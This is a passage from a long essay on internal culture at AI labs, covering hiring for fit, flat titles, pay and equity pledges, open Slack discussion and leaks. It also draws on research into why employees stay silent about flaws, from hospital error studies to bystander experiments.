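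Long, unscripted follow-ups are the best defence against coaching, since a candidate who has invented a dilemma will usually struggle to answer ten minutes of questions about it. But unstructured interviews predict job performance less well. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-analysed decades of research on hiring and found that structured interviews, which put the same questions to everyone, had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. That research measured performance rather than sincerity, but an interviewer who improvises has more room to reward a candidate for being likeable, which Daniela Amodei introduced written criteria to prevent.

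### Hiring for fit and the risk of sameness

Interviewers who hire for fit can end up choosing people like themselves. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American banks, law firms and consultancies, and spent nine months observing one firm's recruiting department. Interviewers looked for candidates who shared their hobbies, backgrounds and manner, and often gave this more weight than likely productivity. More than half ranked fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. Rivera did not measure whether the firms did worse as a result. Her findings may not apply to AI labs, though employees there also judge who would make a good colleague.

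The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that the people in an organisation would become alike even without biased interviewers. People apply to organisations that resemble them, the organisations choose those who fit, and people who fit badly leave. He thought the process started with the founder's goals and could end with a company too uniform to adapt. In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested part of this with personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would predict. Because the data came from a single point in time, the study could not show which of the three steps was responsible, or whether the more uniform organisations adapted less well.

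Daniela Amodei replies that clear criteria stop interviewers from hiring copies of themselves. This is a fair answer to Rivera, who wrote in The New York Times in 2015 that hiring for fit can help a company that defines fit carefully. Anthropic also says it wants disagreement. Bloomberg's reporter said the interviewers want candidates "to be odd in many ways" and to push back, and Huxiu reports that candidates score higher if they challenge the company with good arguments.

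The reply is weaker against Schneider. Good written criteria make people more alike in whatever the criteria measure, and at Anthropic that includes beliefs about AI. According to Huxiu, candidates who worry only about product-level risks seldom pass. The influence continues after hiring. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Dario Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established a "constellation of beliefs" among the staff. A lab may reasonably want everyone to take catastrophe seriously, but somebody who finds such talk overblown might notice ordinary harms that colleagues overlook, or question a safety measure that achieves nothing.

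Selecting for low ego could also work against candour. An employee who loses an argument about a launch and keeps pressing the point can look self-important, even if they are right. Cherny's empiricist gives up an idea when a customer disproves it, which is sensible for product features, but there may be no data to settle a dispute about a rare danger until it is too late.

### One title, several ranks

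Meyer writes that every technical employee at Anthropic, from new recruit to founding executive, has the title "member of technical staff". The title goes back to Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, and OpenAI has used it for both researchers and engineers. With a single title, nobody can compete for a better one, and a new engineer reading a criticism can't tell from the author's title whether to defer to it. People who arrive from senior jobs also lose their old rank. Peter Bailis left his job as chief technology officer of the software company Workday to become an ordinary engineer at Anthropic, according to Huxiu.

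One member of Anthropic's red team, which looks for weaknesses in its models, came from Google. Meyer quotes him as saying that Anthropic's competitors contain fiefs that are "low-key at war with each other", and that he had never felt this at Anthropic. He was speaking as a current employee, and Google is far larger and older than Anthropic, so the difference may have little to do with titles.

By 2026 employees who shared the single title did not all have the same rank. In August Anthropic was advertising for "staff" software engineers at base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). At most technology companies, "staff" is a grade above senior engineer. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic assigns each recruit to one of a series of levels. Anthropic also has a chief science officer and a head of safeguards,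 and OpenAI has a president, a chief scientist and a chief revenue officer. Hiding differences in rank behind a shared title may still reduce everyday posturing, but employees can compete for a level as readily as for a title.

Concealing rank has a drawback. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s about the American women's movement, Jo Freeman argued that groups without formal leaders get informal ones, usually a circle of friends, whom outsiders find hard to challenge because officially they have no power. A newcomer at a lab may likewise need months to learn whose opinion decides things. In *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022), a study of a large sample of video-game companies, Saerom Lee found that flatter companies did better creatively but worse commercially. Lee attributed this to overburdened managers, who leave their subordinates to drift into aimless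 exploration and the power struggles that flat titles are supposed to prevent. Lee measured layers of management, though, and a company can have many layers while giving everyone the same title.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a more radical approach in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said the company generally did not assign roles in advance. Researchers brought their own ideas, called in whichever colleagues were interested and used the company's chips without asking for approval. Once an idea showed promise, management allocated resources to it. His example was multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while running. He said it began as one young researcher's personal interest, and the company then formed a team that spent months on it.

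Such freedom is easier to allow in a small company with spare chips. The account also comes from a founder, and DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model only partly supports it. The report lists contributors alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show rank, but it separates researchers and engineers from data annotators and business staff. Liang rarely speaks in public, and outsiders can't tell whether his description still holds in 2026.

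### Pay without bargaining

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from other labs with enormous offers. Ben Mann of Anthropic said he believed the reports of $100 million signing bonuses and called the sum "pretty cheap", according to Wccftech. He didn't blame anyone for considering the money. Amodei refused to match the offers. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) quotes him as saying on the Big Technology podcast that matching them would compromise the company's "principles of fairness". He argued that if Mark Zuckerberg threw a dart and happened to hit one employee's name, that person should not earn "ten times more" than an equally skilled colleague.

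The same principle applies to recruits. Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, a source told Axios in 2026. If a company matches outside offers, its employees have a reason to seek them, and those who don't will end up paid less than those who do. Colleagues who find out may feel cheated or start interviewing elsewhere too. A rule against negotiating removes that incentive. OpenAI took the opposite approach in June 2025. After several employees left for Meta, its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was recalibrating pay, WIRED reported.

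Good experimental evidence shows that unequal pay can damage a team. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani hired Indian manufacturing workers for a month and randomly assigned each small unit equal or unequal daily wages. Among workers earning the same wage, those with better-paid colleagues produced less, and their attendance was 18 percentage points lower. These effects disappeared when workers could easily see that the better-paid colleague was more productive.

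This last finding bears on Amodei's argument because it is hard to tell how much one researcher contributed to a model that hundreds of people built, so a huge bonus for one of them would probably look arbitrary to the others. Low-paid factory workers may react differently from engineers who are already rich. If Meta had picked out researchers whom everybody recognised as exceptional, the experiment would suggest that paying them more did little harm.

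Amodei had other reasons to hold firm. Anthropic could not have outspent Meta, and refusing on principle sounds better than admitting that. His employees' shares were also rising quickly in value, so staying may have been a good financial decision for some who turned Meta down. At least two engineers reportedly took Meta's offer, according to Jackson.

Shares also undermine the fairness argument, because the eventual value of a grant depends on when it was made. Suppose two equally skilled engineers each received $1 million in Anthropic stock, one in March 2025, when the company was worth $61.5 billion, and the other in June 2026, when it was worth $965 billion. At Fore's figure of $1.35 trillion for the listing, the first grant would be worth about $22 million and the second $1.4 million, before allowing for dilution by new shares. That sixteenfold gap is wider than the one Amodei called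 unfair. He could answer that the earlier recruit took a bigger risk and that the company set both grants by the same rule, but this may not reassure the later recruit. Fore also cites an estimate that 598 employees other than the founders, or about one in nine, had stakes worth more than $100 million.

### Pledges to give shares away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which narrows the gap between them and their staff if they keep the promise. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that the company's stock-market filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the pledge's value at about $112 billion by the time of the listing. Even at the lower price before the listing, a founder who kept only 20% would have had nearly $3 billion.

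Anthropic has also encouraged employees to give, by matching their donations at up to three to one. Early recruits could pledge up to half of their equity on those terms. Someone who pledged $500,000 of a $1 million grant would have sent $2 million to charity, with $1.5 million coming from the company. Recruits since 2025 have had less generous terms. Shareholders pay for the match, and Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that it appeared as a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

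In principle, a pledge to donate reveals something about motives that the stock question can't, because it costs more to a person who wants to be rich than to one who already planned to give the money away. It should also make it somewhat easier to accept a safety decision that hurts the share price. But as Canelakes notes, the donations are worth only as much as the shares. An employee who hopes to fund malaria treatment with them still has a reason to want the price to rise, and that reason may be harder to distrust because it is unselfish.

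A pledge is informative about people's motives only if they make it freely. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who joined the company in late 2022, recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and adding that all the co-founders had done so. He writes that it felt "a bit ambiguous" whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. He was reconstructing the conversation from memory four years later, and the recruiter may have meant no pressure. But candidates who think the job is at stake have a reason to agree whatever their motives, just as they have a reason to give the right answer about the stock going to zero. Unlike giving that answer, keeping the pledge means giving up two-thirds of their shares.

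## How labs keep internal discussion open

When founders call a company open, they may mean that leaders tell staff the truth, that staff can challenge leaders, or that teams let each other see their work. A company can have one of these without the others. For example, a chief executive may brief staff honestly but punish anyone who objects, and research teams may share every result with each other but be afraid to criticise their leaders.

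At Anthropic and OpenAI, most internal discussion happens on Slack, a workplace chat system organised into channels. Any employee can read a "public" channel, but outsiders can't. The table lists the main practices that people at the two companies have described.

| Practice | Who speaks and who can answer | What record remains | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly address (Anthropic) | The chief executive talks, then staff ask questions | A document of three or four pages | Leaders informing staff |
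| Chief executive's Slack channel (Anthropic) | He posts, and employees can reply | Posts and replies | Leaders informing staff, and staff challenging them |
| Internal surveys (Anthropic) | Staff answer, and he responds in writing | His written responses | Staff telling leaders what worries them |
| Notebook channels (Anthropic) | Any employee posts, and colleagues can reply | A running feed that colleagues can search | Teams sharing work |
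| Prototypes built without permission (OpenAI) | Anyone builds, and colleagues join in or don't | Code and Slack threads | Teams sharing work |
| All-hands meetings (OpenAI) | The chief executive talks, and staff question him | Sometimes a leaked transcript | Leaders informing staff, and staff challenging them |

### Amodei's talks, posts and surveys

Every two weeks Dario Amodei talks to Anthropic's staff for an hour, working from a three- or four-page document. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video. Staff call the talk the Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ, a name he told Patel he had fought because it made him sound as if he was "going off and smoking peyote". He covers three or four topics, such as the models in training, the products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions.

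The talk is meant to connect Amodei directly with Anthropic's employees. The company had 2,500 of them when he described the talk in February 2026, and he said a direct connection was hard to achieve through a chain of managers "six levels deep". If each of six managers passed on 90% of what the chief executive meant, the people at the bottom would get about 53% of it.

The DVQ is less useful for challenging him. He chooses the topics, and only a few people in an audience of that size can ask anything, in front of their colleagues. Between talks he posts in his own Slack channel, often about something he has noticed or a question someone has asked. He also writes about concerns that come up in internal surveys. A survey can reach people who would never ask a question in public, especially if it is anonymous, but he didn't tell Patel whether it is, what questions it includes, or whether an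 answer has ever changed his mind.

Amodei said he wanted a reputation for telling staff the truth and wanted to avoid "corpo speak", the defensive language that companies use in public. Employees can judge fairly well whether he deserves that reputation because, unlike outsiders, they can compare what he says about a model or product with what they see at work.

### Notebook channels and arguing with the boss

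The fullest public account of how staff answer back comes from Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, in *Head of Growth (Anthropic): “Claude is growing itself at this point”* (Lenny's Newsletter). He said everyone at the company has a notebook channel in Slack that works like a personal Twitter feed, where they post what they are working on, what is going well and the occasional provocation. Someone in sales or marketing can follow a researcher's notebook without arranging a meeting or asking a manager.

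Leaders also use notebooks to give direction, which may be good management but is different from debate. Avasare had recently posted about being comfortable with "leaving money on the table", meaning his team should accept weaker growth figures to protect safety, the brand or the user's experience. New engineers read the post and learned that Anthropic differed from their previous employers. He told Lenny's Newsletter that posting like this lets a leader spread their views through a growing organisation and "run a tighter ship".

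Avasare described a debate that began when an employee disagreed with something Amodei said at an all-hands meeting. The employee wrote in Amodei's notebook channel, in Avasare's paraphrase, "I didn't appreciate how you said this", and a big argument followed in front of everyone. Avasare said the company encourages people to challenge its leaders publicly, and that this builds trust.

Raising a concern openly lets others who share it see that they are not alone. A written answer that everybody can read also makes it harder for a leader to tell two people different things, as Sutskever accused Altman of doing.

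This is still one anecdote, told by a senior employee on a podcast that many potential recruits listen to. Avasare is enthusiastic about the company and said he had not met a single colleague who had "checked out", although he also admitted to being sceptical before he joined. He did not say what the argument was about, whether Amodei changed anything, or how the employee got on afterwards. By his account, the employee objected to how Amodei had put something, which is probably a good deal easier than telling the chief executive to delay a model that the company expects to earn billions from.

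### The "hive mind"

Steve Yegge, an outside software engineer who worked at Amazon and Google during their years of fastest growth, had long conversations with nearly 40 people at Anthropic over four months, from co-founders to sales staff. In *The Anthropic Hive Mind*, he writes that employees describe the company as a hive mind that runs on "vibes". Someone builds a prototype, colleagues try it and change it, and people gather around whatever seems to be working. Employees compared this to improvised theatre, where each performer accepts the last idea and adds to it. Yegge heard that Anthropic plans no more than 90 days ahead, and that it launched Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, ten days after someone first had the idea.

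He warns readers that the essay is "just hunches", and he has friends at the company, but it is more revealing than most praise. He writes that people who upset the hive mind are gently pushed to the edges, "and maybe beyond". They have to contribute ideas "in the right ways". An early employee called this "the death of the ego".

This could be a problem for safety. Performers in improvised theatre must not refuse the scene, but a safety objection is often a refusal. A group that is very good at building on each other's ideas may have little practice at being told to stop. In *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling*, rlsutter objects more broadly that Yegge's model "ignores the psychology of the people doing the innovating" and that organisations of this kind reliably break.

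Yegge also found it hard to get the staff to talk. He thought they knew they would become extremely rich if they avoided drawing attention to themselves. He was describing how they talk to outsiders, so this doesn't contradict Avasare's account, but the prospect of that money could also make people careful about what they say to their bosses.

He thinks people fight when a company has more people than work, and that Anthropic lacks infighting because it has far more work than people, not because of talks or notebooks. He says Google was a wonderful place until April 2011, when Larry Page became chief executive, cut the number of projects and kept all the engineers. People then began to build empires and claim projects they would never get around to. At Amazon, a colleague told him, nobody fought over projects because everyone was "always slightly oversubscribed".

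If Yegge is right, Amodei's culture owes much of its success to growth and will face its real test when growth slows. But the theory rests on his memories of a few companies, and it leaves out computing power, the resource labs are shortest of. A lab can have endless work and still not have enough chips, so the theory should predict quarrels over them even while the lab is growing.

### Ideas from below at OpenAI

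The engineer Calvin French-Owen estimates in *Reflections on OpenAI* that he received about ten emails in his entire time at the company. Everything else ran on Slack, where Altman, Brockman and other executives regularly joined in. When he arrived in 2024 and asked about the research plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. The head of the Codex team told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". If a researcher's idea showed promise, a team formed around it. The team that planned to do the work usually made the technical decisions.

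French-Owen attributes the meritocracy he found at OpenAI to this freedom. It also helped teams cooperate. When his Codex team needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the ChatGPT managers for help and had two people the next day.

One drawback of this freedom was that several teams often built the same thing. He counted about half a dozen internal code libraries for jobs such as managing queues. Some duplication is useful, because nobody knows in advance which version will be best, but half a dozen ways of managing a queue suggests that teams weren't looking at each other's work. He also writes that problems people considered boring or already solved probably wouldn't get worked on. This matters more at an AI lab than at most software companies, because a lot of safety work is checking things that are probably fine.

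Leaders shared information much less freely than researchers shared ideas. OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions and guarded its revenue and spending figures especially closely. French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff.

In early 2026, a dispute over military use of AI tested how far OpenAI employees could challenge a decision. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that on the afternoon of Friday, February 27, Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might reach its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI reached one within hours. Staff therefore heard about the deal before the public did,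 but had almost no time to argue about it.

OpenAI staff argued about the company's Pentagon deal after it was made. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted on X that he personally did not think the deal was worth it, and nearly 500,000 people saw the post. In an internal memo, Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI renegotiated the contract to forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from other companies.

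Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* shows employees asking Altman tough questions at another all-hands the following Tuesday. He told them they might think one military strike was good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

This is better evidence of staff influence than Avasare's anecdote, because a specific decision changed within days. But it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to employees, since customers were also switching to Claude, outside critics were attacking the contract, and someone had chalked graffiti outside the office. Staff and independent analysts asked for outside lawyers to read the full contract and explain it to worried employees. Without the contract, employees may be unable to judge the chief executive's answers, even if they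 are free to ask him anything.

### Google DeepMind

Accounts of internal debate at Google DeepMind are scarcer. In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. When someone asked executives to respond to the letter at a town hall that June, Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. TIME reported in August that employees felt they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles.

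The employees could organise, object and ask their leaders a question in front of colleagues, but the company still moved in the opposite direction. The discussion could still have been sincere, since leaders can listen carefully and disagree. A lively town hall is therefore weak evidence that staff affect what a company does.

### Bridgewater's radical transparency

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares Amodei's style to "radical transparency", the management system Ray Dalio developed at his hedge fund, Bridgewater Associates. Bridgewater took the idea much further than any AI lab is known to have done. It recorded almost all its meetings so that employees could listen to them later. During meetings, people used an app to score one another on dozens of qualities, and everyone present could see the scores. The software combined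 these into a measure of each person's "believability" on a subject, which could give some people's votes more weight than others'.

Dalio's favourite evidence that it worked was an email in which an employee, Jim Haskel, gave him a D-minus for rambling through a client meeting unprepared. Dalio has quoted the email in talks and in his book *Principles* (2017). The story closely resembles Avasare's about the notebook channel. Each is told by the company's own side and concerns how the boss performed in a meeting, and neither involves a large decision.

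Critics have said that such bluntness can make employees more guarded. In 2016 The New York Times reported on a complaint in which an employee called Bridgewater a "cauldron of fear and intimidation". Bridgewater disputed the account, and the employee later withdrew the complaint. Rob Copeland, a journalist who interviewed many former employees for *The Fund* (2023), described colleagues publicly interrogating one another until some cried. He also reported that staff had adjusted the rating software so that negative scores could not lower Dalio's believability rating. Dalio called the book sensational and inaccurate. Former employees who talk to a journalist may well be the unhappiest ones, but Dalio had a reputation and a bestselling management philosophy to protect.

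Anthropic's notebooks have no known scoring system, and employees can decide what to write in them, which removes a lot of what people hated at Bridgewater. But both companies have a founder who invites criticism and also has the most say over the right way to give it. If the accusation about the ratings is true, Bridgewater required people to disagree with everyone while largely shielding one person from that disagreement.

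### Too much to read

Avasare called Anthropic's Slack "a whole maze", and French-Owen found OpenAI's incredibly distracting until he had organised it. The amount of text grows with the company. If 5,000 employees each posted 100 words a week in their notebooks, reading one week's posts would take about 33 hours. Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, says in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge* that the results of the company's early research were disappointing, because workplace conversation did not turn into knowledge and people still had to repeat themselves.

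Anthropic keeps internal discussion open by giving Claude broad access to it. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) explains that new channels are public by default and that teams write down their decisions where AI agents can find them. The company draws a few security boundaries around whole workspaces, so nobody has to decide who may see each document. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), members of the team described asking Claude when a new model was coming out, since it can search Slack to see who has said what.

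These accounts also advertise Claude Tag, the product that does the searching, so they mention few drawbacks. One drawback is that a popular message may be wrong. A Chain of Thought podcast episode with DeLanghe describes Slack as an accidental knowledge system that ranks recency and engagement above correctness. A summary of such a record could easily leave out a lone engineer's unanswered message that a test looked wrong.

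Another drawback is that people write differently when everything they write is searchable. DeLanghe thinks that once a company has restricted access to its sensitive material, the main reason people move to private messages is discomfort with being seen "mid-process". Yegge describes a three-person start-up, SageOx, that records all its conversations and lets everyone see everyone else's mistakes. He and its founders agreed that most developers would be very uncomfortable with this. Avasare uses Claude to search Slack for signs that teams are out of step with one another. This is a sensible way to catch confusion early, but managers could use the same search to find out who disagrees with the plan.

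### Leaks

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that he could be "entirely unfiltered" with staff he trusted. Later that month, within hours of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, he wrote a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The memo apparently went out over Slack, Fortune (2026) reported. In it, he called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's staff "gullible". Someone gave the memo to The Information. Amodei apologised for its tone the following Thursday, as the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Axios reported.

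Anthropic's CEO said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. If so, his staff had read a sincere memo that he no longer fully believed a week later. Unfiltered writing is honest about the writer's mood, but it may be a poor way of telling people what is true. It is also easier to be blunt about a competitor than about one's own company's failures, though candour about those failures would help employees most.

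Large companies are prone to leaks even when each employee can be trusted. Suppose every employee has only a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking a particular memo. The chance that it gets out is about 0.5% with 50 readers, 22% with 2,500 and 39% with 5,000. A chief executive who knows this will eventually write every memo as if the press would read it.

Two older companies, Google and Meta, have limited their staff question sessions, partly because of leaks. For years Google held a weekly meeting where any employee could question the founders. In 2019 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made it monthly, citing a coordinated effort to leak what people said there and a fall in weekly viewing from 80% of staff to about 25%. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg complained to Meta's employees that everything he said leaked, according to a leaked recording reported by 404 Media, and the company began skipping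 questions whose answers might cause trouble if they leaked.

The other response is to let fewer people see sensitive work, as OpenAI does with its restricted workspaces. Labs have good reasons for this, because a stolen training method could be worth a lot of money and details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. But employees who can't see another team's results can't notice mistakes in them, and mistakes may matter most on these sensitive projects.

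### Debates that decide nothing

Labs that encourage open argument still need a way to settle it. Yegge writes that Anthropic has no central decision-making authority and that people "all just kind of realize it at once" when an idea works. Anthropic can hardly make every decision this way, given that its chief executive explains its strategy every fortnight, but it may make small product decisions like this. French-Owen summed up the rule for engineers at OpenAI as "code wins". Bridgewater used weighted votes to settle disagreements.

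Letting people build things and see what catches on works for product features, but not for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Hiring Cherny's empiricists has the same limit. Someone with authority has to make that decision, and may not have long. Amodei told Patel he worries that one of the most consequential choices will come when someone walks into his office with a half-page memo and gives him two minutes to pick A or B. In that case, the notebooks and the fortnightly questions will help only if the relevant objection has already reached him.

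## Why staff may stay silent in a friendly workplace

Employees who are free to raise an objection often don't. Some are afraid, but studies of hospitals and companies suggest that others stay quiet because they think their objection isn't ready or feel it isn't their place to make it. These reasons remain even when colleagues are friendly, and friendliness sometimes adds to them.

### Eight hospital units

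In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors, but she found the opposite, as Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* explains in its summary of her 1996 paper. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. Error rates were higher in units that rated their nurse manager's coaching highly and in units that reported good working relationships, with a correlation of 0.74 in each case.

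Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were hiding fewer mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking matched the error rates closely, with one exception. For errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that also showed up in the charts, it was only 0.31, which could easily be chance. In the harshest unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

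The study covered only eight units, and nobody knows how many errors occurred, so it can't show whether the open teams were safer. It does show why a count of reported problems is hard to interpret. If one team at an AI lab reports ten flawed tests a year and another reports none, an executive can't tell from the reports whether the second team is more careful or more afraid to report.

Edmondson said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that this was a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of an organisation's culture. A junior engineer at Anthropic may therefore care less about how Amodei takes criticism than about what happened the last time someone on their own team admitted a mistake.

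### What psychological safety goes with

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) tested the idea at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, roughly as many as Anthropic has now. She asked 427 members of 51 teams how much they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Managers who received each team's work rated it separately.

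About 39% of the variation in people's answers about safety was between teams, so the answers partly described the team. Teams that felt safer also said they sought feedback, discussed errors and experimented more, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the outside managers rated this learning behaviour, probably because people who like their team tend to rate everything about it highly. Safety also correlated with the managers' ratings of performance, at 0.47, but the link disappeared once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account. This fits her theory that safety helps a team only if its members use it to ask questions and correct mistakes.

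How long members had been on a team made no significant difference to how safe they felt. Coaching from the team's leader and having enough information and resources mattered more. So the long history that founders point to may not make people candid, even if it helps to keep a team intact. One employee in a management team said that colleagues "try to figure out what [the team leader] wants to hear" before saying what they think.

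The study covered one company at one time. Later research has mostly confirmed its associations but hasn't established what causes them. In 2017 M. Lance Frazier and four colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with sharing information and learning. Manzoor and colleagues found that workload and pressure on resources, both common in AI labs, were among the recurring barriers to psychological safety in software teams.

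### Unspoken rules

People can also feel safe on their team and still believe that certain remarks are out of bounds. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined this in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation and then using surveys. They found that employees follow rules about speaking up that they seldom question, and that these rules hold back even suggestions meant to help the company. Five of the rules significantly improved the explanation of who stays silent.

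Suppose an engineer suspects that a test for dangerous capabilities was too easy. Her manager designed the test, so criticising it would mean criticising him. She has only a hunch, with no data and no better test to propose. Taking her concern to the head of safety would bypass her manager, and raising it in a meeting would embarrass him in front of the team. She also has a performance review next month. Each of these worries corresponds to one of the five rules, and she could have all of them even if her manager has never punished anyone for speaking up.

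She might not even feel afraid. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that reluctance to speak can feel less like fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness". A staff survey that asks whether people fear retaliation would miss this. (Fear is sometimes reasonable too. Employees at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, may have thought harder about the fifth rule since then.)

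Anthropic's custom of criticising leaders in their own notebook channels is an attempt to overturn the unwritten rules against embarrassing the boss and going over a manager's head. But having so many scientists on staff probably strengthens another rule, that people need data before they speak up.

### The odds that someone speaks

Even in a large lab full of clever people, a flaw that many of them notice may go unreported. Suppose 20 people notice a flaw in a model and each has a 5% chance of raising it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each has only a 1% chance, that falls to 18%. Small changes in each person's willingness to speak can therefore greatly change the chance that a flaw is raised, which is a good reason for a chief executive to spend a lot of time on culture.

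Both figures are too high, because people don't decide independently. Anyone who knows that 19 colleagues have seen the same flaw may expect one of them to report it, or assume that somebody already has. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were also listening. If five people each had a 31% chance of acting, at least one would help 84% of the time, so five listeners would be no better than one.

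The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the same problem mathematically in 1985. Suppose that everyone in a group of *n* people gains *b* if anybody speaks, but whoever speaks loses *c*. Speaking is worth *b* − *c*. If each person stays silent with probability *q*, waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), because a person who waits gains *b* unless all the others stay silent too. People are indifferent between speaking and waiting when *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. If *c* is half of *b*, each member of a pair speaks half the time, and the chance that at least one of them does is 75%. In a group of 20, each speaks only 3.6% of the time, and the chance that anyone does falls to 52%. Adding witnesses can therefore make silence more likely, although real engineers are less calculating than this and some would report a flaw whatever their colleagues did.

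Colleagues also tend to have the same reasons for keeping quiet, which makes it more likely that nobody speaks. Suppose 20 people each have a 5% chance of objecting before any launch. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 64%. If instead each has a 10% chance before half of all launches and no chance before the other half, because the deadline is too tight, the average is still 5% but the chance that someone objects falls to 44%.

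Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. A first objection makes a second and third more likely, but this doesn't change the 64% figure, which is the chance that anyone speaks at all.

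### Can a lab appoint a dissenter?

If nobody objects to a plan, a manager could ask someone to argue against it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. In the devil's advocate groups, the other members knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. The sincere dissenter improved the number and quality of people's solutions more than any of the three devil's advocates did. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

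A study of experienced employees had similar results. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three initially preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

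Nemeth told Schlitz that nobody can really argue with a person who is only pretending to disagree. She was more positive about the practice at Finchwood Capital, an investment firm. Whenever the firm decides to buy shares, it requires someone to spend several days writing a memo against the purchase and then defend it under questioning. Nemeth called this about as close as a firm can get to real dissent without an actual dissenter, though the evidence is anecdotal.

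These results pose a problem for labs that hire for shared beliefs. Each time a lab rejects a candidate who is unconvinced by its mission, it loses a possible sincere dissenter, whom a colleague playing devil's advocate would only partly replace.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis believed that a group's closeness could make its decisions worse. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he studied American foreign-policy disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that groupthink is most likely when a close-knit group is cut off from outside opinion, has no methodical way of examining options, is under pressure, and has a leader who has already shown a preference.

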